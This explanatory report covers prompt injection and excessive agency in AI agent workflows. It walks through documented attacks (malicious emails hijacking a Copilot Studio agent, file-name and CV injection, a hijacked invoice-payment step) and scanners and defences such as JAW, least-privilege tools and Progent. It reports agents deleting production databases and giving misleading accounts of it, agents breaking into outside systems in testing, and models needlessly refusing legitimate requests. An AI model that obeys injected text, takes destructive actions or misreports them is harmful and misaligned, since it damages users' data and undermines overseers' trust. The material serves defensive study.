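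Zenity built a copy of a customer-service agent that the consultancy McKinsey had created with Copilot Studio, then attacked the copy by email. The agent read incoming emails, looked up customer data and wrote replies. One malicious email got it to reveal the names of its data sources, and another got it to send the contents of a customer file back to the sender. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Copilot Studio Agent Vulnerability to Prompt Injection* (2025) calls Zenity's report "sobering reading", although it describes many researchers' reports as overhyped.

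Microsoft classed the flaw as critical and issued a fix within two months. Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer* reports that, judging by its tests, the fix was mainly a classifier that caught the original messages, so differently worded ones might still work. In a version that the Cloud Security Alliance published, Zenity advises builders to specify exactly which addresses can trigger an agent. That would stop the attack on an internal mailbox, but a customer-service mailbox has to accept email from strangers. There, the builder could let the agent look up only the sender's own customer record.

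A later Copilot Studio attack, ShareLeak, used a SharePoint form instead of an email. Microsoft patched the flaw in January 2026. The security company that found it concluded that the patch did not fully prevent data from leaking, according to Claw Times.

### Text in a code repository

On many public software projects, anyone can open an issue (a bug report or request) or comment on one. Some projects use an AI step to sort new issues, so a stranger's words reach the model before any programmer has read them. Fendley and colleagues ran a large scan of GitHub and n8n for workflows exposed in this way.

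Tenable's *Github Copilot Chat Prompt Injection via Filename* documents the same weakness in a coding assistant built into the programmer's editor. The assistant added file names from the open folder to its prompt, so whoever named a file could write part of the prompt. In agent mode, the assistant can act on a project as well as answer questions about it. When Tenable worded a file name as an instruction, the assistant followed it, though not on every attempt. Tenable rated the problem as medium severity.

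A builder might check the body of a document but forget to check its name. Issue titles and comments need the same care. Sotiropoulos gives an example in which a GitHub tool returns details that an attacker wrote, and the agent treats them as guidance on what to do next.

All of these are goal hijacks. Whether an issue-sorting step also has excessive agency depends on what its account can do. Sorting requires permission to apply labels, but not to change code or read stored credentials. A hijacked step that can only apply labels could mislabel an issue, and a maintainer could correct the label.

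### Two deleted databases

Replit sells an agent that builds software from requests in plain language. In 2025 it deleted the live production database of a customer who was building an application on the platform. According to Sotiropoulos, whose slide mistakenly calls the database Replit's own, the model hallucinated a maintenance task that nobody had requested and ran the command for it. Its later responses were misleading and did not report the deletion. In response, Replit began separating customers' development databases from their production ones.

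Sotiropoulos lists this incident under rogue agents (ASI10). It is also a case of excessive agency, because the agent had permission to delete live data and could do so without confirmation. Without that permission, the deletion command would have failed. The incident was not a goal hijack, because no outside text redirected the agent.

PointGuard AI's *Autonomous but Not Controlled*, a security vendor's article, describes a similar case from April 2026. A coding agent deleted a company's production database and its backups in nine seconds, despite guardrails. Nobody can notice an alert and intervene that quickly, so only a restriction or approval requirement set up beforehand could have prevented the deletion. Keeping the backups under an account the agent could not use would have made the data recoverable.

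TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) covers models from OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers that broke into outside systems during testing in the summer of 2026. These models, too, overreached without a malicious instruction. But most of them were attempting cybersecurity challenges, so these cases are weak evidence of what an agent would do while processing invoices or tickets.

### When the verdict is the target

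An AI step without tools can still be worth attacking because of how its output is used. In David C's example, which is an illustration and not a recorded incident, a candidate hides text in a CV only to get a better score.

If a recruiter reads every CV and treats the model's score as a suggestion, a false score gains the candidate little. But if the software automatically invites everyone who scores above 7 and rejects the rest, the same score, from the same model and prompt, decides who gets an interview, and an honest candidate may lose a place.

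The invoice workflow would have the same weakness if the firm replaced its agent with a text-only step and let a later branch pay every invoice that step labelled "approved". An auditor would find that the AI step has no tools or credentials, but a supplier could still get paid by hiding text in an invoice that makes the step approve it.

The attack is prompt injection and fits agent goal hijack only loosely. However, the workflow has excessive autonomy because it makes a payment based on one label. To prevent this, the firm could have ordinary code compare the supplier, quantity and price with the purchase order and allow the payment only if they match, so that the label could delay a payment but not trigger one on its own.

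This kind of attack is also hard to notice afterwards because a false score looks like any other score, whereas a data leak requires a message or web request that someone might find in a log.

### Demonstrations and losses

Microsoft knew of no exploitation of EchoLeak, and the accounts of the other hijacks describe researchers' tests, not thefts. Some records don't make this difference clear. OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, covers the spring 2026 flaws in Copilot Studio and Agentforce. Its title suggests that companies lost data, but its summary describes vulnerabilities that a security company discovered. The AI Agent Index labels the ServiceNow case more clearly, as "risk research, not an incident report". Anyone who counts incidents from such sources needs to check each entry.

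The demonstrations are good evidence that the attacks were possible, because they succeeded against real products and led several vendors to make changes, but they don't measure how often criminals try them. An attack like EchoLeak or ShadowLeak might also leave so little trace that the victim never finds out. Researchers keep finding new examples. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, counted four teams that broke AI agents within ten days in July 2026. Underhill (2026), in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, reported in August that criminals were developing tools for such attacks.

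### The 65% survey

In an August 2026 report, Enterprise Management Associates (EMA), a research and consulting firm, found that an AI agent had acted outside its intended scope or authorised access at 65% of the organisations it surveyed. EMA prepared the report for Cequence Security, which sells protection for AI agents.

EMA surveyed 202 IT and security leaders at organisations with at least 1,000 employees. Cequence Security's *New Cequence & EMA Research* describes these organisations as "deploying or evaluating" agentic AI, so some may have had little experience of using it daily. TechInformed reports that 71% of the organisations were headquartered in North America.

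The 65% combines two answers. About 29% of respondents reported a measurable impact on the organisation, and about 36% reported a near miss caught before it caused material harm. IT Brew's *Most organizations have agents acting outside of intended scope* wrongly presents the 29% as a share of the 65%, which would mean about 38 organisations reported an impact instead of about 59.

Respondents also estimated how quickly they could deal with an out-of-scope action. SecurityInfoWatch's *As Agentic AI Scales, Enterprises Face Gaps in Detection and Control* gives the full range of answers:

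| How the organisation would detect or contain the action | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Within minutes, automatically | 32.2% |
| Within hours, with manual steps | Nearly 55% |
| At a scheduled review | 8% |
| Only after measurable impact | 4% |

These are respondents' opinions of their own systems, not measured response times. *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that seven organisations said they most often first learned of such behaviour from an outsider, such as a customer or partner.

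The survey is weak evidence of how often agents overreach. Respondents had to decide for themselves what counted as "outside its intended scope", which could cover anything from opening an unnecessary file to deleting a database. The results do not break down impacts by type or severity, and the headline figure combines hijacks with ordinary errors. It also counts organisations rather than incidents, so a company where one agent overstepped once in a million runs counts the same as one where it happens every day.

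Many respondents also lacked the records they needed to know the answer. About 46% could not easily produce a complete record of what a given agent had done in the previous 30 days, and 47% had no reliable list of their agents. Undetected cases would make the true share higher than 65%, while a generous reading of "scope" would make the reported share too high. The survey cannot show which effect is larger. Even if the 202 respondents were a random sample of such organisations, the margin of error would be about 7 percentage points either way.

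Another survey, conducted by the Cloud Security Alliance and sponsored by Zenity, found that only 8% of organisations said their agents never exceed their intended permissions. In EMA's survey, just over a third reported no known out-of-scope action. The samples differ, but the wording of the questions can also make a large difference, because a respondent who knows of no violation may still hesitate to say that violations never happen.

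EMA's report, as quoted by IT Brew, also calls excess access "the direct mechanism" behind the 65% rate. The survey found that 94% of respondents were at least somewhat confident that their agents had no more access than they needed, but only 33% gave new agents just the access their task required. This mismatch is a good reason to check permissions instead of relying on confidence. But to support its claim about cause, EMA would need to show that agents overreached less often at organisations that restricted access than at those that did not.

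## Tracing what reaches the AI step and what it can do

Anyone securing an AI step, or judging whether it is secure, should first write down what outside text reaches the step, what the step can do, and where its results go.

### The procedure

The workflow file is a good place to start. Tang, Zhou and Chen (2026) note in *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows* that an exported n8n workflow records which steps follow the AI step and which tools connect to it, but not how the workflow behaves when it runs. To observe that, the assessor needs a test copy with dummy accounts.

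1. List every event that can start a run. An email trigger is obvious, but the same workflow may also start from a form, a chat message or a timer. Timed runs belong on the list because an outsider's text can wait in a queue until the next run collects it.

2. Mark who can write each field. In an email, Fendley and colleagues treat the subject, sender, body, headers and attachments as fields an attacker controls. On GitHub they include file names, branch names and the author's name on a code change. The firm's own records count too if they contain text that an outsider once typed into a form.

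3. Follow each field into the prompt. Reading the prompt template is not enough, because text also arrives when the model looks something up. Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions*, recommend putting only an issue's number in the prompt and letting the agent fetch the issue with a restricted command. The template then contains nothing a stranger wrote, but the model still reads the stranger's text one call later. In the test copy, the assessor can put a harmless, unique word in each field and search the recorded requests to the model for it.

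4. List the tools that run in practice. The software may refuse calls to a tool that it offers to the model, and new tools may appear during a run, for instance when the agent creates a sub-agent. The assessor should call each tool and note which records, folders or addresses it accepts.

5. List the secrets within reach. These include the credentials the tools use, the confidential records they can open, and anything that other programs on the same machine hold. In Google's component for running its Gemini agent on GitHub, the software withheld credentials from the commands the agent ran, but Fendley and colleagues found that the agent could still get them from another program on the machine. Google has fixed the flaw.

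6. List the channels by which results leave. Emails and web requests are the usual ones, but a public comment, a changed record or an image that loads automatically can also carry data out.

7. Follow the output into later branches until the run ends. Only 23% of the n8n workflows that Tang and colleagues studied run in a straight line, so there will often be several branches to follow.

Existing scanners tend not to trace where the model's output goes. Wang and colleagues examined 13,392 GitHub workflows that call an AI action (a ready-made component that runs a model) and confirmed 496 that an outsider could exploit. In 419 of them (84.5%), the outsider's influence passed through the model's output into a later script. Four other scanners, which stopped tracing at the prompt, each found between 66 and 78 of the 496. The comparison favours Wang and colleagues' scanner because it supplied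 the 496 cases. Even so, 393 of the cases involved no agent that could itself act on the injected text, so an assessor who looked only for hijackable agents would have missed them.

One of Google's official example workflows checked only part of the model's output. The model read new issues and returned a list of issue numbers with a label for each. A later script checked the labels but not whether the numbers belonged to the issues the model had been asked about, so text in one issue could change the label on another. More than 100 other workflows had adopted the example or a close variant before Google corrected it. A firm would make the same mistake if it checked that a payment's amount was plausible but not that the payment was for the supplier who had sent the invoice.

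### The invoice step traced

For the invoice step as first installed, the trace looks like this:

| What to list | What the assessor finds |
|---|---|
| Events that start a run | Any email to the invoice mailbox, from anyone |
| Fields outsiders can write | Sender's name, subject, body, attachment names, all text in the PDF (visible or not), and the contact details suppliers gave when they registered |
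| Fields that reach the prompt | All of these, plus purchase orders and any older email the model opens |
| Tools that run | Read the whole mailbox, send mail, read and edit supplier records, read purchase orders, create payments |
| Secrets within reach | The firm's correspondence, its prices and its suppliers' bank details; the mail and accounting logins, which the model uses through its tools without seeing them |
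| Channels by which results leave | Emails to any address, payments, and the reference text that a payee sees on a payment |
| Later steps that use the output | The next bank run, which sends every payment the step has created; the queue, which displays the model's own account of each invoice |

The danger lies in a path through several rows, such as the one the hidden white paragraph took from a PDF to the prompt, the supplier record and a later run of bank payments. No single row is alarming by itself, since a firm has to accept email from strangers and somebody has to pay suppliers.

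The trace also shows a path that neither of the earlier runs used. The model can open any message in the mailbox, so an attacker can put instructions in an email with no invoice attached. If the model searches a month later for correspondence about a disputed bill, it may find that email and read the instructions. A filter that inspected only newly arrived invoices would not stop this attack.

The queue is also a weak point because its status line comes from the model, so after a hijack the clerk may be reading text that the attacker influenced. The accounting system's list of changes to supplier records would be better evidence.

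### Direct and indirect triggering

Fendley and colleagues call triggering direct when an outsider's action starts the run, as in the invoice step, which anyone can start by sending an email. They call it indirect when someone with authority starts the run after looking at the outsider's material. For example, a project's maintainer might read a stranger's bug report and then ask an agent to work on it.

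Attackers can get around the human review that makes indirect triggering seem safer. They can hide instructions where the reviewer is unlikely to notice them, such as in a collapsed section or in invisible characters. They can also submit harmless content, wait for the reviewer to check it, and change it before the model reads it. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use attack.

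Suppose the invoice firm requires a clerk to open every invoice before the AI step processes it. One supplier sends a link to its billing website instead of an attachment. The clerk follows the link at ten o'clock, sees an ordinary bill for £900 and releases it. Somebody then replaces the file, so when the AI step downloads the invoice again at noon, the model reads a document the clerk hasn't approved. The workflow could prevent this by saving the file the clerk opened and giving the model that copy. This wouldn't protect against hidden text, which the saved copy could still contain.

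Agents that do their own checking have the same weakness. Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, built a benchmark of 66 tasks to study agents that check something, such as a file, and use it later. Three countermeasures together reduced the share of vulnerable runs from 12% to 8%. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) describes follow-on work that found the same weakness in ten open-source browser agents, where a web page can change between the agent's plan and its action. A trace should therefore record whether each field's author can change it after the check.

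### Automating the trace

Fendley and colleagues built a program called JAW that carries out much of this procedure on GitHub Actions and n8n workflows, then attacks the workflows to test the result.

JAW begins with path analysis, representing the workflow as a graph in which each connection is labelled with the condition for taking it. A path from a trigger to the AI step is open if an outsider can set the fields they control so that every condition along it is true. JAW searches for such values with a constraint solver, a program that finds values satisfying a set of conditions. In the invoice workflow, the conditions might be that the message went to the invoice address and has an attachment, and anyone can meet both. An outsider could not meet a condition that a manager has approved the sender, because JAW's threat model excludes attackers who can set approvals. When the code is too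 complex to analyse, JAW classes the path as unknown rather than open.

JAW then runs the workflow with a marker in each field and follows the markers from step to step. This shows whether the software shortens or filters the text before it reaches the prompt, and where in the prompt the text appears, for instance under a heading that labels it as untrusted.

To find out what the agent can do, JAW intercepts the model's reply and substitutes its own tool call, which the surrounding software handles as if the model had made it. The test therefore shows whether the software would carry out the call, regardless of whether the model would make it.

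Finally, JAW uses a language model to write an attack, runs the workflow and revises the attack if it fails. An attack counts as successful only if there is concrete evidence, such as a planted secret appearing in a public comment. Fendley and colleagues ran these tests in private copies with fake secrets. Path analysis took 52 seconds per workflow on average. The marker and tool tests took about eight minutes and cost $0.62 in model fees. 90% of the workflows that reached the attack stage finished it within an hour.

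### What the totals count

JAW found 4,174 hijackable workflows among 112,568 on GitHub (3.7%) and eight among 9,154 n8n templates (0.09%). Both totals include workflows without an AI step. Fendley and colleagues collected n8n's entire public template gallery and selected GitHub repositories only for recent activity and for having workflows. They describe no filter for AI steps.

Tang and colleagues confirm that many public n8n workflows do not use language models. They found 6,003 that do, after removing duplicates and templates with almost no content. If the gallery that JAW scanned held about the same number, the share would be 0.13%, still very low. Fendley and colleagues do not explain why the share is so much lower than on GitHub. One possible reason is that many templates start on a timer or by hand, so an outsider has no easy way in.

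On GitHub, the share among workflows with an AI step is almost certainly higher than 3.7%, but the study does not say how many workflows have one. As a rough guide, if JAW's dataset contained as many AI workflows as Wang and colleagues' collection (13,392), about 31% of them would be hijackable. Wang and colleagues confirmed only 496 in their own collection, which is coincidentally also 3.7%.

The two studies define the problem differently, which probably explains part of the gap. Wang and colleagues treat a workflow as protected if only maintainers can start the AI step. By that standard, 362 of the 881 workflows in which outside text could reach somewhere harmful were protected. Fendley and colleagues also consider attacks in which a maintainer starts the run without noticing the hidden or altered text. Some workflows that Wang and colleagues count as protected could therefore be hijackable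 under Fendley and colleagues' definition.

Neither study measures how many companies are exposed. The n8n templates are published examples, and a firm that installs one will add its own accounts and change its steps. The GitHub workflows are real, but they serve software projects, not finance departments. JAW also supplied the secrets it then stole, so a success shows that a secret in that position would leak, not that the project keeps one there. However, JAW may have missed hijackable workflows among the paths it classed as unknown or where it ran out of attempts.

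The 4,174 findings are also not independent, because they involve only 15 ready-made actions. A flaw in one popular action can expose thousands of workflows, but its developer can fix it for all of them. Copied text is harder to repair. In February 2026 GitHub corrected a template for summarising issues that had let a model's output run as a command, but Wang and colleagues still found 93 workflows that used the old version. A firm that builds its invoice workflow from a template should therefore trace its own copy, even if the developer has since fixed the original.

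### How three layers of defence performed

Fendley and colleagues divide the defences they encountered into three levels. Prompt-level defences are instructions and warnings in the text the model receives. Model-level defences come from training that makes the model refuse harmful requests. Code-level defences are limits that the surrounding software enforces, such as a list of permitted commands.

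The experiment compared JAW with two general methods for getting a model to break its rules, AutoDAN-Turbo and an evolutionary search, and with a version of JAW that lacked the information from its tool tests. The targets were nine combinations of a GitHub action and a model, and each method had up to ten attempts in each of three trials. The experiment did not separate the prompt level from the model level.

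| Attack method | Combinations where it got past the prompt and model | Combinations where it achieved its goal |
|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 4 of 9 | 2 of 9 |
| Evolutionary search | 6 of 9 | 3 of 9 |
| JAW without tool tests | 9 of 9 | 5 of 9 |
| JAW | 9 of 9 | 9 of 9 |

The two general methods succeeded only against the one action that lacked strong code-level restrictions. In the other six combinations, they sometimes got past the model, but the software blocked the harmful step. JAW also got past those restrictions, because its tests had shown which calls the software would accept. It needed an average of 1.0 to 2.3 attempts to get past the prompt and model, and 2.3 to 6.0 to complete the attack.

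The code-level restrictions these developers had written therefore made the attacks harder but were not enough to prevent them. According to Fendley and colleagues, a list of permitted commands may include one that has the same effect as a forbidden command, and software that isolates an agent's files may leave its network connection open. An attacker can find such gaps in advance when the component is public, as these were. A firm's private workflow would be harder to study, although an attacker could still learn something from how it responds to emails.

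The experiment is small and some of its results are hard to explain. For example, JAW without its tool tests failed in all three combinations that lacked strong restrictions, while a version with even less information succeeded in them. The experiment also used older models, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. FrontierBreach results suggest that the strongest current models resist more attacks, so prompt and model defences would probably work better today. But the gaps in the code-level restrictions do not depend on which model is used.

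### OWASP's expense-reimbursement agent

Security teams also look for weaknesses by threat modelling, a structured way to think through how a system could fail. OWASP bases it on four questions: what is the system, what threats does it face, how will the team respond to them, and was that response adequate? The team can answer the first question with a trace. For the second, it can use OWASP's agentic taxonomy, which lists threats and applies them to an imagined agent that reads employees' expense claims, processes the attached documents and routes the claims for payment.

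Some of the nine threats it finds would also appear in a trace of the invoice step. Hidden text in a claim leads the agent to prioritize speed over verification, so it approves large payments without checking them. A false invoice makes the agent email customer records to an outsider. Weak role checks let it switch to an administrator's account.

Other attacks develop over many runs or involve people and other agents. A claimant submits slightly altered fraudulent claims until the agent, which learns from earlier cases, begins to accept them as normal. An injected instruction gets a second agent to delete fraudulent transactions from the log. Another attack floods the human reviewers with thousands of trivial requests until they start approving everything, including the large fraudulent ones.

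OWASP's *Multi-Agentic system Threat Modeling Guide v1.0* (2025) applies the taxonomy to systems with several agents. *Case Studies*, a summary of the guide's examples, lists further problems with an expense agent, several of which need no attacker. The agent may approve a receipt once and flag the same receipt the next time. It may apply an old expense policy because nobody updated the database it searches, or skip the validation step because the software allows steps to run out of order. According to the summary, the most dangerous problem is a chain of errors in which the model invents a rule, the search finds a passage that seems to support it, and the agent approves the claim. These are plausible scenarios, not recorded incidents.

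JAW would miss most of the problems described in the last two paragraphs. It tests whether an outsider's input can cause a specific harm, so it would not detect an outdated policy or a tired reviewer. It also assumes that the attacker is outside the organisation, whereas the people who submit expense claims are employees. It detects only the harms that its operator has defined, so it would not flag the toner invoice unless the operator had defined paying £75 for a £60 box as a harm.

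A checklist has the opposite weakness, because it names a threat without establishing whether the system is open to it. Two assessors could consider "privilege compromise" for the same step and reach different answers without either of them testing what the step can be made to do. Three of the 11 representative cases that Fendley and colleagues describe had both prompt-level and code-level safeguards. An assessor using a checklist might have marked the threat as dealt with in all three, but JAW hijacked them.

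*MATRA* (Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues, 2026) connects general threats to a particular system. The assessor first rates how badly the organisation would suffer if each of its assets were compromised, then draws an attack tree, a diagram of the ways an attacker could cause that harm. For the invoice firm, the worst outcome might be that a supplier's money goes to a stranger. One branch of the tree is to change the bank account in the supplier's record. Another is to use the step's mail tool to email the finance department in the firm's name and ask for an urgent transfer. The trace shows that both branches are open to anyone who can send an email, and that removing only the permission to edit supplier records would leave the second open.

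## Cutting tools and permissions down to the task

The tools for editing supplier records and sending mail are the easiest to remove from the invoice step, since its task requires neither. Other excess capabilities are harder to remove because they come bundled with something the task needs, such as a mailbox connector or an accounting login.

### OWASP's mail summariser

OWASP gives three remedies for its example of a mail summariser that a malicious message turns against its user, one for each root cause. The developer can choose a tool that only reads mail. The developer can also request a read-only scope, or permission, when connecting to the mail service through OAuth, a standard that lets a program use part of someone's account without their password. Or the assistant can draft messages and leave the user to press "send" on each one.

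Any of these measures would block the attack, but they can fail in different ways. A read-only extension protects the user until an update adds a reply function. With a read-only scope, the mail service rejects any attempt to send, whatever functions the extension contains. Requiring the user to press "send" protects only users who read the drafts. Summarising never requires sending, so the developer can combine the read-only extension with the read-only scope without removing anything the user needs. OWASP also suggests limiting how many messages the extension can send in a given time, but lists this among measures that only reduce the damage.

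The assistant's summaries could still be wrong or manipulated after these changes. If its answers can load images, it could also leak mail the way EchoLeak leaked data from Copilot.

### Removing tools and narrowing the rest

A builder should start by disconnecting every tool the task doesn't use, then remove unneeded functions from the rest. A builder could instead leave every tool connected and instruct the model to use the least powerful one that works. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models make this choice. Each of its 544 scenarios offered six tools that could all complete the task, three of which had more power than necessary. The weaker tools sometimes returned temporary faults, such as connection errors.

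Six of the eleven models used a needlessly powerful tool in more than 30% of scenarios. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%, but faults led even good models to use powerful tools more often. GPT-5.2 started with a powerful tool in only 5 scenarios, but switched to one in 13 more after trying a single weaker tool, and in another 35 after trying two. In tests on three small Qwen models, an instruction to prefer weaker tools helped, but less so once those tools had failed. Training a model to refuse harmful requests did not reliably help. It lowered the rate from 68.8% to 62.5% in one small model and raised it from 50.4% to 60.7% in another.

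No attacker took part in these tests. If the purchase-order look-up times out, the invoice step might use a general database tool that somebody left connected. Newer models may choose tools better, but removing an unneeded tool prevents any model from using it.

Open-ended tools, such as one that runs any command or fetches any web address, should be replaced with specific ones. OWASP gives the example of an application that must write its output to a file. A tool that runs shell commands could do this, along with anything else the operating system allows, whereas a tool built for the purpose can only write the file. Limiting the shell tool to a list of permitted commands is a weaker remedy, because the list can include a command with the same effect as a forbidden one, as Fendley and colleagues found.

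The invoice firm faces this choice when a supplier sends a link to a billing website instead of an attachment. A tool that can fetch any web address would retrieve the invoice, but a hijacked model could also use it to leak confidential data by putting it in the address, as happened in ShadowLeak. A narrower tool would accept a supplier number and an invoice number, reject anything in the wrong format, and build the address from the website the firm has on file for that supplier.

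### Restricting the account behind the tools

The account a tool uses needs its own limits, in case the tool has a flaw or more functions than the builder realised. OWASP's *General controls*, part of its guide to AI security, recommends separate credentials for reading and writing. The invoice step could use one login that can only read purchase orders and another that can only prepare payments. A fault in the look-up tool then couldn't change anything in the accounting system.

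OWASP also advises that a tool act with the rights of the user who made the request, not through a shared account with access to everyone's data. This suits an assistant that an employee opens and questions, but not the invoice step, where a run starts with an email from a stranger who has no account at the firm. That step needs its own account, with only the rights its task requires. Acting as the requesting user can also give an agent too much power, as it did in the ServiceNow demonstration, where that user was an administrator.

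Short-lived credentials limit how long an agent has access. Cai, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Who Grants the Agent Power?*, built a prototype for Android phones that creates permissions for one task and revokes them when the task ends. In their demonstration, a user asked an agent to register for an app and fetch the verification code from an email. The temporary permissions let the agent read mail from the app's domain but not send any. The email also contained an instruction to forward private messages, and the software blocked the attempt. The attack failed because the agent was not allowed to send mail, not because its permissions expired, and this was a single demonstration without a benchmark. Expiry cannot stop a hijack while the credential is still valid. It mainly helps by making a stolen credential useless soon after the theft and by removing the need for someone to remember to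 revoke access.

Finally, the receiving system should decide whether to carry out a request, without relying on the model's judgement. OWASP recommends that this system check every request against its security policy, a principle called complete mediation. *SudoBench* (Siu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence for this advice. It tested ten models on 135 pairs of scenarios set in an invented consulting firm. The two scenarios in each pair contained the same request, but one fact made it legitimate in one and unauthorised in the other. For example, a memo asking for a file came from a verified colleague in one scenario and an unverified outsider in the other.

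When the software withheld that fact, as four agent platforms in the study do, the models carried out both requests in 55% of pairs. When it labelled the source of each text and listed the user's permissions, the models handled both requests correctly in 49% of pairs. They still failed to complete 37% of the legitimate requests, often because they considered the material sensitive.

An external check that blocked every unauthorised call would have raised the score only to 63%, because it cannot make a model complete a request it has declined. Moving authorisation out of the model, as advised, therefore prevents forbidden actions but does not reduce needless refusals. The models tested date from spring 2026 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

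The receiving system's access list also does not show which text led the model to make a request, as Siu and colleagues note. Protecting against requests prompted by outside text therefore depends on how the workflow separates reading that text from choosing actions.

### The invoice step before and after

The weights below are illustrative. Limited reading has a weight of 1. Reading a whole mailbox, or preparing an action that something else must complete, has a weight of 2. An action that reaches outsiders, moves money, or changes where money goes has a weight of 3.

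| Power | As first installed | Weight | After the cuts | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read mail | Whole mailbox | 2 | Invoice folder only | 1 |
| Send mail | To any address | 3 | Removed | 0 |
| Read supplier records | Yes | 1 | Yes | 1 |
| Edit supplier records | Yes | 3 | Removed | 0 |
| Read purchase orders | Yes | 1 | Yes | 1 |
| Payments | Create | 3 | Draft | 2 |
| **Total** | | **13** | | **5** |

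The total falls by 8 points, or 62%, and 6 of those points come from removing two tools. The step can now do less than the trimmed version in the earlier toner example, which could still create payments. A draft stays in the accounting system until a check outside the model releases it. When a supplier changes banks, an employee now has to update the record.

The percentage depends heavily on the weights. *Ajar* (Sharma, Lin et al., 2026) uses a steeper scale of 1, 3, 9 and 27, based on whether an action can be undone and whether it affects other people or funds. Each reading power counts as 1, and so does drafting a payment. Editing a supplier record counts as 3 because a clerk can change it back, while sending mail and creating payments count as 27 each. On this scale, the same cuts reduce the total from 60 to 4, a 93% reduction.

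This scale gives little weight to editing supplier records, although that permission led to the £48,000 payment to the attacker in the earlier example. Both totals also leave out the added risk of dangerous combinations, such as reading confidential mail and sending mail. A firm can use such a score to compare two versions of the same step, but the score doesn't measure the chance of a loss.

A hijacked step could still do harm after these cuts. It could:

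- draft the £3,000 toner payment, or pay a genuine invoice twice;
- reject or delay a supplier's invoices;
- look up other suppliers' prices and bank details, then copy them into a payment's reference text, which the payee would see if the payment went out;
- write a misleading status line in the queue that the clerk reads.

It could no longer change a bank account, email anyone or complete a payment.

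The firm can reduce the remaining risk by restricting data as well as actions. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) applies least privilege to five things: which tools the model can see, whether the current step needs the tool, which arguments the model can supply, how much data comes back, and what authority the model can pass to another agent. So far, the firm has mainly cut the invoice step's list of tools. The step doesn't need bank details, because the accounting system can fill in the account from the supplier's number. Ordinary code can also write the payment reference, so the model can't leak data through it.

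### Permissions for each task

The invoice step does the same task on every run, so the firm can write one list of permissions for it. An agent that does whatever employees ask needs different permissions for each request. Companies usually give such an agent every permission a person in the same role might need.

Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, tested a narrower approach, in which a small language model reads a task's description and predicts which permissions it needs. The data were 600 synthetic tasks from an invented company with six departments. Each task was labelled with the permissions it needed from a list of 15, such as reading a database or emailing outsiders. Each permission had a risk weight of 1, 2 or 3, and the weights add up to 31. Noyan trained the model on 500 of the tasks and tested it on the other 100.

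Limits based on the department's role removed 27.9% of the weighted exposure created by giving every task all 15 permissions. The classifier alone removed 84.2%, and combining it with the role limits removed 84.4%. The classifier left an average of about 4.9 points of weighted exposure per task, of which only about 0.5 was more than the task needed.

However, the measure counts every removed permission as a gain, so a system that granted nothing would score 100%. The classifier withheld at least one necessary permission in 21% of tasks, or 23% with role limits added. Before the experiment, Noyan had decided that a deployable system must withhold necessary permissions in fewer than 10% of tasks and reach a precision of at least 0.90. Precision is the share of granted permissions that tasks needed, averaged across permission types. The recommended setting reached a precision of 0.915 but failed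 the other condition, and no setting met both. When Claude Haiku 4.5 was the classifier, it withheld a necessary permission in only 11% of tasks but granted an unnecessary one in 42%.

Some errors arose because permissions were too broad. Permission to read the database accounted for 34% of the remaining excess risk because it covered both harmless and sensitive data. In a trial, Noyan replaced the classifier's decision about external email with a fixed list of allowed cases. The share of tasks lacking a permission fell from 21% to 18%, and precision rose.

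Noyan also tried rules that forbid certain pairs of permissions, such as reading a database and making web requests. These rules changed nothing when the classifier was working. With only role limits in place, they removed 11.5% to 13.6% of the exposure in three departments but blocked 6% to 31% of legitimate tasks there. Nearly all of the blocked tasks needed only one permission from the pair, but their roles included both.

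Noyan acknowledges that the classifier would grant excess permissions if an attacker poisoned the task description. Noyan tested it only on legitimate tasks, so the 84.4% does not measure resistance to attack. If the invoice firm used such a classifier, it should supply the designer's description of the job and never the text of an email. But that description would be the same on every run, so the firm might as well write the permissions by hand.

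### Rules for each tool call

Permission to draft payments doesn't specify the payee or the amount. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that controls these details through rules about a tool's name and arguments, the values the model fills in. A rule can, for example, let an agent send Slack messages only to Alice. Before a call runs, software checks it against the rules and blocks it unless a rule allows it, and the model that requested the call has no part in this decision.

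In the invoice workflow, a rule could allow a payment draft only if the supplier matches the one on the purchase order and the amount doesn't exceed the order's total. The toner order came to £2,400, so this rule would block the hijacked £3,000 draft even though drafting payments is part of the step's job. The software would have to get the order's total from the accounting system, because a hijacked model could supply a false figure.

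It's harder to write rules for a task whose needs change midway. Shi and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in Alice's email. The agent learns that it must read other messages and post a summary on Slack only after it opens the email. One of those messages could contain an attacker's instruction to forward the inbox. The legitimate request for new permissions and the malicious one therefore both come from text the agent reads during the task.

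Progent deals with this in three steps:

1. A language model writes the first set of rules from the user's request, before it sees any outside text.
2. As the agent learns more, the model can propose new rules. A constraint solver, the kind of program that JAW uses to analyse workflows, checks whether they would allow any call that the current rules forbid.
3. If they only narrow what the agent can do, the software applies them at once. If they would allow something new, they need approval.

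Shi and colleagues tested Progent on two benchmarks in which the data an agent retrieves contains malicious instructions. The attack success rate fell from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, which covers banking, travel, Slack and office tasks, and from 70.3% to 3.9% on Agent Security Bench. Only 6% of the rule changes on AgentDojo would have expanded the agent's powers, so a human reviewer would have had few requests to consider.

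In these tests, though, the software approved every expansion automatically to imitate a careless user. The safeguard against expanding powers without approval therefore played no part in the 1.0% result, which reflects how well the model wrote the rules. On AgentDojo, the first set of rules without updates reduced attack success to 2.5%. When a person reviewed the first set and every expansion, no attack succeeded. Another defence, which let a model choose whole tools in advance without restricting their arguments, allowed more attacks to succeed than Progent did, and agents completed fewer tasks.

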